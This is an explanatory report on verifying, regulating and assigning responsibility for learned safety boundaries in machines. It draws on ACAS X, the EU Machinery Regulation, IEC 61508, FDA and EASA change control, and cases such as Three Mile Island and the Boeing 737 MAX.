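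A more direct solution is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, provided the total is not too large to store. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to get proofs that hold for the running program, and Jia and Rinard had also recommended networks with such simplified numbers. Converting a network to fixed point changes its weights slightly, so engineers have to verify the network after conversion.

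Timing creates another gap. The usual barrier condition assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real controllers act at intervals and regard the difference as an open question. If a filter acts ten times a second, a vehicle at 10 m/s travels a metre between decisions. Shakhesi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by writing the condition in terms of the next step:

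h(next) − h(now) + γ(h(now)) ≥ Lw.

Here γ determines how much of the current margin the system may use in one step, w is the largest disturbance, and L limits how much a disturbance of a given size can change h. If a gust can reduce h by at most 0.3 m per step, the predicted margin must include 0.3 m in reserve. The proof then covers the moments when the controller acts, but not necessarily the time between them.

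### The frozen logic of ACAS X

ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, shows how engineers can handle safety logic that nobody wrote line by line. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it as a successor to the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

The designers used probabilities to describe how two aircraft might move, and assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then worked backwards to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in every state, and stored the results in a large table. The designers tested the table in simulated encounters and in flight, adjusted the penalties and recalculated it when they were not satisfied, and then froze it.

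The ACAS X optimisation has no random start, so the same model and costs give the same table. In that respect, ACAS X is more like a numerical grid than a neural barrier function. It is good evidence that engineers can reproduce, test and accept a computed boundary, but not that they can do so when the training is random or the data keep changing.

The neural-network version is a closer comparison. For drones, the table took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, to imitate it in less than three megabytes. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex, a verifier they published in 2017, on these networks. They checked statements about the networks' advice, for example that a network would recommend a sharp right turn when another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. Reluplex proved some of the statements, timed out on others,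 and found cases in which a network broke a required rule.

These proofs cover only the networks' advice. They do not show that two aircraft will stay apart if they follow it, which also depends on how the aircraft respond. Jia and Rinard report that other researchers later saw Reluplex occasionally give wrong results on large tests. Most learned boundaries have no reference to check against, but the engineers who trained these networks still had the original table, so they could compare a network's advice with the advice it was supposed to imitate.

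### What freezing restores and what it gives up

When engineers freeze a learned boundary, its weights do not change while it is in service. They can give each version a number and record its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so an investigator can confirm that a machine was running the version the engineers had checked.

What freezing makes repeatable depends on what else the engineers keep.

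| To repeat | Engineers need to keep | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary's behaviour | Weights, software and processor type | Rounding, if the order of additions varies |
| The proof | Weights, equations of motion, failure set, verifier and its settings | Whether the verifier finishes, if the time limit or minimum region size changes |
| The training | Data, code, random seed and library versions | Rounding differences that grow during training |

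The first two rows matter most in an accident investigation, because investigators need to know what the boundary was and whether it met the conditions. They can establish both from the frozen file without repeating the training. The objection about reproducibility is therefore much weaker for a frozen boundary than for one that keeps learning. It is still serious if the engineers did not keep the records, or if they have to replace the boundary and cannot explain why the new one differs.

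Ma and colleagues show how software can enforce some of this record-keeping. Their framework stores a hash of the data. Engineers also write down the pass criteria before training and store a hash of them, so nobody can loosen a criterion later without leaving a trace. In one run, a network learned from 31,415 recorded flights and finished its first training step with a low error but failed the flight test that followed, so the framework stopped the process before the next stage could use the network.

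In the same project, 62.8% of simulated flights were good enough to keep, compared with a predicted 60.7%. The framework flagged the difference but continued because the result was within the range the criterion allowed. Such records enforce only the limits that people chose, and the example comes from the framework's developers.

A frozen boundary cannot follow changes in the machine, such as brake wear. Engineers can allow for such changes in advance by proving one boundary safe for a range of conditions. Dawson and colleagues do this for uncertain quantities such as a drone's mass. If the equations of motion depend linearly on the quantity, an action that satisfies the barrier condition at both ends of the range satisfies it everywhere in between. For brakes that deliver anything from 4 to 5 m/s², the boundary at 10 m/s would have to be 12.5 m, the stopping distance with worn brakes, even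 while the brakes are new.

Alternatively, the proof can include braking strength as an additional state variable. The weights stay frozen, but the boundary moves between 10 and 12.5 m as the measured braking strength changes. This recovers the lost distance, but it adds a variable to verify and requires the measurement to be correct.

Engineers have to release a new version for changes outside the range. If they have equations of motion and only a few state variables, they can retrain the network, rerun the old counterexamples and repeat the proof within hours. That is fast enough for brakes that wear over months, but too slow for a drone whose software updates its model of the wind twice a second. For the drone, engineers would have to verify the rule for updating the filter instead of each updated version.

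## What laws and safety standards require

A manufacturer that has frozen a learned boundary and proved it safe must still meet the safety law for its product before selling it. These laws, and the standards that explain how to meet them, show what regulators will accept. They are weak evidence of how dangerous learned boundaries are, because regulators wrote many of them before they had much experience to draw on. According to the minutes in the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), a representative of Europe's standards bodies said that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems.

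### Who sets the limits under the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines such as industrial robots and forklift trucks, along with safety components sold separately, including software. It excludes cars, aircraft and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. It also excludes software that only balances loads on a power grid (Payne, 2026, *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*).

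Section 1.2.1 of Annex III covers control systems. Point (d) requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then modify the settings or rules "where such modifications could lead to hazardous situations". This ban applies "including during the machinery or related product learning phase".

This is close to Samizo's position that people must set the envelope, but less strict. A manufacturer may use data to work out the limits before the sale if it assesses them and takes responsibility for them. Limits may also change during learning if the change could not create a hazard.

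Suppose a forklift travels at 4 m/s and its brakes can slow it at 2 m/s², so it needs 4 m to stop. If wear reduces that to 1.6 m/s², it needs 5 m. Software that detects the wear and moves the boundary from 4 m to 5 m makes the forklift safer, and point (d) would normally allow the change. Moving the boundary back to 4 m after a repair is different, because the forklift could hit someone if the new brake estimate is wrong.

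The manufacturer could rule out this hazard by never letting the boundary fall below 5 m, the distance needed with the most worn brakes that its maintenance rules permit. But then the software could only add to the 5 m, even when new brakes would make a shorter distance safe. Alternatively, the manufacturer could try to prove that the updating rule never produces an unsafe boundary. Point (d) does not specify how strong such a proof must be.

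The regulation therefore directly covers drift caused by a machine's own updates, but it covers wear mainly through maintenance. For parts that could break, the instructions must specify the inspections needed for safety and, where appropriate, which parts wear out and when to replace them. A mechanic following these instructions may notice that a brake is worn without finding out whether the learned boundary still suits it.

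### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

Manufacturers can certify most machinery themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories that an outside body must assess. Four are conventional equipment, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components and systems built into machines, both "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions".

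The European Union explains in the preamble that such systems might make harm more likely and more severe because they depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to other devices. It cites no accident records to support this. Under the criteria for later changes to the list, a category with a serious inherent risk can qualify simply because no agreed standards cover it or because nobody is sure how to assess the risk.

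Mahler (2024) notes in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A system that keeps learning on the machine clearly qualifies. Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a neural network that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes also qualifies. Most machine learning reaches the market in this form.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that frozen networks, whose weights no longer change, count because their behaviour came from training rather than a programmer's instructions and can therefore be unpredictable. Intertek would gain from this reading because it sells assessments of AI systems, but the preamble gives the reading some support. Opacity and dependence on data are problems for frozen networks too. The preamble also exempts only software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and is programmed only to execute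 certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its boundary in the ordinary sense.

Payne describes a narrower trigger, an algorithm that continuously updates its collision-avoidance settings from sensor data, and contrasts it with static navigation software. Annex III supports this reading. It requires manufacturers to assess hazards that may arise during a machine's lifecycle from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. That wording makes most sense if the behaviour changes after the sale. The term "self-evolving" also fits poorly with a file that stays the same for years.

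The narrow reading fits the wording better, but a manufacturer that relies on it takes a legal risk. The European Commission is writing a guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports in *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that the first chapters of the Commission's guide were approved on 5 November 2026. They explain points (a) and (f) of section 1.2.1, but not point (d). The draft on AI safety functions had not been fully approved by October. The finished guide will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

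Four industry associations, including those for construction equipment and machine tools, complained about this uncertainty. They asked the Commission to postpone the AI provisions until at least 24 months after it had settled how to interpret them. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, the European Trade Union Confederation objected that delaying outside assessment would create more uncertainty and more machines that break the rules. The associations dropped the request in their next position paper, published in March 2026, without giving a reason.

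Under the narrow reading, manufacturers have a strong incentive to freeze their boundaries, since they could then avoid the outside assessment unless another category applied. But a frozen boundary cannot adjust as the brakes wear, and an outside assessor might have asked how the manufacturer planned to deal with that wear.

### Records of software and decisions

The dispute also affects which records a machine has to keep. The table lists the Annex III requirements that matter most for a learned boundary.

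| Requirement | Machines covered | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the installed software needed for safe operation | All | At all times |
| Log interventions and each uploaded version of the safety software | All | Five years after the upload |
| Record data on safety decisions made by software | Those with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy | One year after collection |
| Allow people to correct the machine so that it stays safe | Those with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy | At all times |

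The version log answers part of the objection about reproducibility, because investigators can find out after an accident which boundary the machine was using.

The record of decisions would help them more, because it could show whether the software detected the danger and how it responded. If a frozen network does not count as self-evolving, the regulation does not require this record for it.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver has no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Even where the regulation requires a record, the record's stated purpose is only to prove compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request. The driver and the injured colleague have no right to it under these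 provisions. Mahler notes that the data could matter in deciding who was accountable, and that other laws might require its disclosure. Product liability law has its own rules on evidence.

### When the owner changes the boundary

The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees when it sells the machine. Anyone who later makes a "substantial modification" must repeat the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the machine meets the regulation. The definition of a substantial modification is narrow, so this rule does not settle who is responsible after every update. A change counts only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes certain further protection necessary. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system,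 or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

If a warehouse retrains its forklift's boundary and makes it a metre too short, the risk increases, but the obvious remedy is to reinstall the old weights rather than add a guard. It is therefore unclear whether the warehouse has made a substantial modification. Point (d) should prevent the problem earlier, because it requires the manufacturer to design the forklift so that operators cannot make hazardous changes to its safety settings.

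A self-evolving machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", but Mahler points out that the user often decides what a robot does and where it goes, and may change both frequently. He expects technical standards to specify how a manufacturer can set limits in advance for tasks it does not choose.

### What the July 2026 amendment changed

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, would also have applied its requirements for high-risk systems to many of these machines. In July 2026, the EU amended both laws to avoid the overlap. Machinery now falls mainly under the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to that regulation's Annex III. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

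Some of the AI Act requirements due to move into the Machinery Regulation concern drift. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. If a system keeps learning, its provider must also address feedback loops, in which the system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. The Machinery Regulation's present rules on control systems focus more on preventing dangerous changes than on detecting when a boundary has become outdated.

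Ståhl and Romani describe the wait as a two-year limbo and argue that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks, indicates that the existing safety requirements still apply in full. Both points are correct. From January 2027, a manufacturer will have to set the limits and prevent hazardous changes to them. The AI-specific monitoring requirements may follow up to 18 months later, and their strength will depend on what the Commission writes.

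Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply with the corresponding requirements. IBF Solutions reports that the first of these received official recognition on 14 October 2026. It covers quality management, so it can help a company establish who approves a new version of a boundary, but it does not specify how to test one.

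### Safety integrity levels and IEC 61508

Engineers often turn to IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, for the technical detail that laws leave out. The standard describes the safety bag, and it also assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on how much the function must reduce the risk.

For functions that people rely on continuously or more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates. The last column of the table gives the failure-free hours needed to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than the highest in that range. These hours come from the earlier formula, T ≈ 3/r, where r is that highest rate.

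| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

For functions needed less often, the levels use the chance of failure when the function is called on. SIL 1 allows at most one failure in ten demands. The APODIS predictor missed about one disruption in seven at JET, so it would not have met even that limit. (It was protecting an experimental machine, and nobody claimed a safety integrity level for it.)

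These rates are targets for the whole safety function, but engineers calculate them mainly from random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in it recurs whenever the same conditions occur. An example is a frozen boundary that is wrongly set so that 4 m counts as a safe distance. IEC 61508 therefore controls software mostly by specifying how engineers should design, check and change it, with stricter methods at higher levels.

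The 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of software design techniques, with no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4. The entry covers AI that helps a system predict and correct faults while it runs, though engineers sometimes treat it as a ban on all AI in safety functions. A team can still use a technique marked "not recommended" if it records its reasons and agrees them with the assessor. The edition predates the neural barrier functions in this field, and the entry does not settle whether a small frozen network with a completed proof is acceptable.

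The standard's ordinary rules are a greater obstacle. Engineers must trace each part of the software to a written requirement, but the National Academies pointed out that a learned component has training examples instead. A forklift's learned boundary could score 99.9% on a test set and still fail whenever a person crouches behind a pallet. To establish a safety integrity level, engineers have to know how often that failure happens and what its consequences are.

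The way machine learning teams fix failures also conflicts with IEC 61508. When they find a failure in a learned safety boundary, they usually add examples and retrain, which may change every weight. The standard requires engineers to first analyse what a modification could affect and then repeat the relevant checks. If retraining could affect everything, they have to repeat every check. Bound propagation can make this practical for a small network, but not yet for most systems with many state variables.

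Engineers can reduce the conflict by writing the requirement at a higher level. They can specify the failure set, the equations of motion and the condition that the network must satisfy, even though they cannot list every state in the safe set. A verifier can then check the network against that specification. This works for braking but not for tailgating, which has no such specification.

IEC 61508 addresses much of the objection about reproducibility and limits drift from careless updates. It also requires named roles and independent assessment, which helps with accountability. Periodic tests can reveal a failed sensor or weak brakes, but testing at a few standard points may miss errors in a learned boundary elsewhere.

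### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in 2024 to fill some of this gap. IBF Solutions describes it as the first basis for developing and controlling safety functions that use AI. The document covers the properties and risks of these functions, methods for building them, and the use of AI to design conventional safety functions.

The report separates the role of an AI component from the difficulty of assuring it. A component may be part of the safety function, affect it indirectly, be isolated from it, or serve only as a development tool. For example, a learned boundary that triggers the brakes is part of the safety function. A learned controller paired with an independent safety system can count as isolated if engineers show that it cannot interfere with that system.

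TR 5469 then sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that give the required properties.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods is sufficient.

A system's class depends on the available evidence rather than on whether it is called AI. A small neural barrier function arguably belongs in Class II if the equations of motion are known and the proof is complete. A tokamak disruption predictor is much closer to Class III, because physicists have no reliable equations to check it against.

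TR 5469 gives engineers better terms for arguing about verification, but as a technical report it contains only information, with no requirements that a product could meet. ISO and IEC planned its successor, TS 22440, as a technical specification with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. An assessor can use a specification to decide what to demand, but it becomes compulsory only if a law or contract requires it.

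### Freezing before approval or planning for updates

Aviation and medicine show two ways to regulate changes to a learned component. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out the first in its machine learning guidance, the second issue of which appeared in 2024. The guidance covers models that developers train in advance and freeze at approval, but not systems that keep learning in service. The developer has to define the model's operating conditions and show that the training and test data represent them. A new version counts as a change to an approved design. The designers of ACAS X also froze their logic table before putting it into service.

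This approach addresses the objection about reproducibility well, because the aircraft runs the same model that was approved. It also prevents unreviewed updates from moving the boundary and makes it easy to identify the company that holds the approval. However, a known error may stay in service while a correction goes through approval, and the operator still has to watch for changes in the aircraft or its surroundings.

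European aviation rules may become more specific. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the July 2026 amendment extended the Commission's duty to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in aviation. Aviation authorities keep their own approval procedures.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the second approach for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without new submissions. The plan must describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The updated device must keep its intended use, and a change outside the plan may need a new submission.

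A similar plan for the forklift might allow the manufacturer to change the braking estimate to anything between 1.6 and 2 m/s². At 4 m/s, the boundary could then move between 5 m and 4 m. The plan could require the manufacturer to run every test that earlier versions passed on each new version, repeat the proof, and go back to the old version if either check failed. A regulator would have approved the range and the checks, but not the specific boundary each new version uses.

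Such a plan addresses the objection about accountability well, because the manufacturer commits in writing to a range and a method. How well it deals with drift depends on the tests. If the plan required only that average accuracy not fall, an update could still turn some correct answers into wrong ones, as in the experiment by Ricci and colleagues. A plan that covers retraining also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice worn brakes in time.

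Like the FDA's approach, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess foreseen software updates in advance, and it does not treat a planned change as a substantial modification. But it has no equivalent procedure for a regulator to approve a detailed plan for every manufacturer that wants to update a boundary. A notified body, the independent organisation that assesses self-evolving components, could examine such a plan during its assessment. In April 2025, the notified bodies had a working group on AI safety features but had not settled how to divide the task among themselves.

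EASA and the FDA regulate different products, whose failures have different consequences. Neither agency's approach is evidence that frozen boundaries or planned updates are safe.

### The 2025 guidance for industrial plants

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance is non-binding advice for operators of plants such as power stations and waterworks.

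The agencies warn that AI such as large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these plants. They also list a model's gradual loss of accuracy as a risk, and recommend human oversight and a safe way to keep operating if the AI fails. This advice is close to Samizo's design, which keeps language models outside the control loop.

The warning applies less clearly to a small frozen network that computes a barrier function. Unlike a large language model as normally used, such a network can produce repeatable output and may come with a proof. An operator could reasonably follow the guidance and still use a verified network as a safety filter, but would need to justify this with evidence about the particular network and plant.

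The agencies hold that people, not the software, remain responsible for functional safety. However, one company may have trained a plant's safety boundary, another installed it and a third updated it. The operator may have had no part in choosing the boundary and no time to correct it.

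## Who is responsible for a learned boundary

Samizo's third objection is that nobody clearly has a duty to explain a learned boundary and answer for its failure. This accountability differs from legal liability, which determines who has to pay after an accident. For example, an insurer can compensate an injured warehouse worker without anyone finding out why the forklift braked late.

### How engineers arrive at a signed limit

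The forklift in the earlier example travels at 4 m/s. With new brakes, it slows at 2 m/s² and stops in 4 m. With the most worn brakes its maintenance rules permit, it slows at 1.6 m/s² and stops in 5 m.

In a conventional project, engineers start from a hazard, such as a forklift hitting someone who steps into an aisle. They judge how likely and how serious this is, and decide that automatic braking must reduce the risk. They then write a requirement, for example that the forklift must stop before it reaches a person it has detected, even from top speed and with the most worn brakes the rules permit. With a top speed of 4 m/s and a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² on worn brakes, the stopping distance is 4²/(2 × 1.6) = 5 m. A colleague checks the calculation, testers try it on a forklift with worn brakes, and a named engineer signs the limit. If the warehouse later asks for a top speed of 5 m/s,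 the reviewer can repeat the calculation and get 7.8 m.

Anyone who asks why the limit is 5 m therefore gets the reason and the name of the person responsible for it. People may still ignore a written limit, as they did at Texas City, but investigators there could compare it with what the operators did.

### The same limit learned from recordings

Now suppose the manufacturer learns the boundary from recorded stops and gets 4 m. The forklift passes its tests. A year later, with worn brakes, it starts braking 4 m from a worker and hits him at about 1.8 m/s. Nobody chose 4 m, but at least five groups influenced it or could have caught the error.

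| Who | What they did | What would have prevented the collision | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collectors | Recorded only new forklifts | Recording worn brakes too | Brake condition, load and floor for each stop |
| Labellers | Marked every stop without contact as safe | Requiring 1 m of clearance | The labelling rule and who wrote it |
| Trainers | Penalised early and late braking equally | Adding a 1 m margin | Training settings and the reasons for them |
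| Integrator | Tested a new forklift | Testing one with worn brakes | Test conditions and results |
| Warehouse | Replaced brakes only at the wear limit | Replacing them sooner | Brake measurements and the installed version |

Each group has a reasonable excuse. For example, the labellers may never have heard about brake wear, and the warehouse followed the maintenance rules exactly.

The records in the last column help only if the manufacturer can trace each released boundary to the recordings, labelling rule, settings and tests that produced it. The manufacturer also needs a written requirement that mentions worn brakes, which is where a conventional project would start. The integrator would then have known to test for 5 m. Without that requirement, investigators could reconstruct every step and still find that no one had decided what the boundary should achieve.

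Assigning responsibility is harder when nobody can write down the requirement, as with tailgating. An engineer can then sign off only on the choice of data, the tests and the error rate, which is a weaker basis for approval than a calculation.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines cause some harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as its operating manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

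Some accidents are nobody's fault even when the control system does not learn. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss.

In a second version, the vehicle steers itself and learns from camera images which ground is easy to cross. If it falls into a hole, the operator can point out that no human command sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias adds that a machine learning by trial and error must make some errors, so its maker cannot promise to remove them all. He also thinks society will not give up such machines, so he concludes that the responsibility gap will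 widen.

The argument fits a forklift that keeps adjusting its own boundary better than one with a frozen boundary. If the software shortens the boundary from 5 m to 4 m after a month of good stops, no engineer has seen the new value. But an engineer decided to let the software shorten the boundary, and could have set a minimum of 5 m. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning machines without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate matter. For a safety boundary, the manufacturer's responsibility is central, because letting the boundary move is a safety decision.

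When the boundary is frozen, the manufacturer has the exact file before the sale. Matthias would object that people can't read what a neural network has stored and can only infer it from tests. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2004, because engineers can use bound propagation to prove properties of a small network if they know the equations of motion. A forklift manufacturer that doesn't know what its boundary does has therefore usually chosen not to find out. The objection still applies to a tokamak disruption predictor, which nobody can check against reliable equations.

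Matthias also denies that statistics can settle who is responsible. Even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, any one of them can still go wrong. Likewise, a conformal margin that covers 95% of stops does not guarantee that it will cover a particular stop. However, somebody chose 95% instead of 99%, and that person can explain the choice.

### Many hands and four kinds of gap

Even if every decision was under someone's control, each person may have controlled too little to deserve much blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes an automated car whose behaviour depends on its driver, the carmaker, two software suppliers, other drivers whose data the system uses, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Any of them might contribute to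 an avoidable crash and still have a legitimate excuse, because nobody in their position could reasonably have foreseen it. Bureaucracies and large companies produced such cases long before machine learning, but AI adds more participants and a component that is hard to explain.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people use "responsibility gap" for four different problems:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm, because nobody intended it, foresaw it or had enough control. All five groups in the forklift example could claim this.
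- A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved cannot explain their actions to one another. The warehouse manager cannot tell the injured worker why the forklift braked at 4 m.
- A public accountability gap exists when a public body cannot explain its decisions to citizens. A publicly owned grid operator could face this if its security boundary came from a supplier that kept the method secret.
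- An active responsibility gap exists when people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Nobody in the forklift example thought that brake wear was their concern.

A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. A log of the forklift's decisions would help the manager explain the accident, but it would not have made anyone think about brake wear beforehand. For boundary drift, the active responsibility gap is the most important of the four, because drift usually does no harm at first, and a person with the duty to look for it could correct the boundary before anyone gets hurt.

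### Arguments against a special gap

Some philosophers deny that learning machines create a new problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 argument by Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame. Society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would similarly accept learning machines if the machines reduce overall risk, the risk to each person is as small as possible, and the permitted failure rate is as low as technology allows.

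Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming the answer. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but the dispute about AI is partly over whether anyone can define it. Which side is right depends on the machine. For the forklift, reasonable care includes a test with worn brakes, and a manufacturer that skipped the test has no excuse. For a new tokamak with no disruption records of its own, nobody can yet specify how much testing of a learned boundary is enough.

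In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard argues that technology creates no responsibility gap, rejecting the views of both the pessimists and those who want to bridge it. On this view, moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process. People could respond to the forklift accident by demanding explanations, changing the test plan and giving somebody the job of tracking brake wear. This is a good account of how responsibility can develop after a failure. But the injured worker gets an explanation only if someone kept the records, which flexible moral practices cannot create after the accident.

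A third reply is that too many people are responsible, rather than too few. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), separates being answerable from being blameworthy. In Kiener's view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. The main example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through pure bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck and walk away. The child's parents are entitled to ask what happened and to hear that the driver took care.

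Kiener then considers an autonomous vehicle that kills someone. The software engineers, the test team, the compliance officers, the interface designers and the user all contributed to the death. This example fits the forklift case better than Matthias's account does, since several groups had a duty to prevent collisions and each helped to cause one. It also explains why someone who says "I followed my instructions" may be free of blame but still have questions to answer.

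But the worker could then receive five honest answers and still not learn why the boundary was 4 m. Kiener says an answer need not be detailed, and that a driver may only need to say that he did his best and the failure was beyond his control. That might be enough when a driver answers to a bereaved family, but an engineer answering for a safety boundary has to explain the distance, because other forklifts may be using it.

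### Operators who absorb the blame

When responsibility is unclear, people often blame the operator who was closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator for an important water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. One valve had stuck open, and another was in the wrong position with no indicator to show it. Managers had known for weeks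 about the pipe problem that started the accident but had kept the reactor running. Elish objects that the early accounts left out the people who had designed the controls and run the plant, though she doesn't deny that the operators made serious mistakes.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board named the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone. It also found that the software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, and that Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before emergency braking, to avoid false alarms. At about 40 miles per hour, a car travels roughly 18 m in that second. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault,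 so this is not a simple case of scapegoating, but the people who chose the delay never had to defend it in criminal court.

The forklift's driver may also take the blame for a boundary that was a metre too short, if the warehouse's rules make the driver responsible for watching the aisle at all times. The driver couldn't see the boundary and had a year of safe stops as evidence that it worked.

Experiments on blame give this worry some support. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming Automated Vehicles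 in Difficult Situations*, compared self-driving cars with cars driven by people. Participants blamed the self-driving cars more, even in situations that are harder for machines. So people don't always excuse machines, and sharing control with a human seems to affect how much they blame them.

A forklift with a safety filter is closer to the shared-control case, because the driver should have stopped and the filter should have stepped in. But participants in such studies read short descriptions that make each error clear. After a real accident, security camera footage may make the driver's mistake obvious, while the error in the boundary stays hidden unless someone tests the boundary. The bias against drivers could therefore be larger in practice. These experiments did not measure that, or how people would divide blame among data collectors, labellers and trainers.

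### The Boeing 737 MAX

Responsibility for an automatic limit can be just as diffuse without machine learning. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, conventional software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

Boeing's engineers first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. It needed two kinds of measurement to activate and could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. They later extended it to low speeds, removed the requirement for one of the two measurements and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that the certification documents had never presented MCAS as one complete function. Each group saw only fragments, so it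 was hard for any of them to recognise the combined effect of the changes.

Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for the first crash, including Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, MCAS's reliance on one sensor, the lack of information about MCAS in the pilots' manuals, a replacement sensor that a repair shop had set wrongly, and gaps in the airline's maintenance records. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. The committee also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees.

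Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that US regulations hold pilots responsible for the aircraft even while software controls it, so the pilots were the obvious people to blame. Here the investigators looked beyond the pilots, and Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors had charged, a former chief technical pilot.

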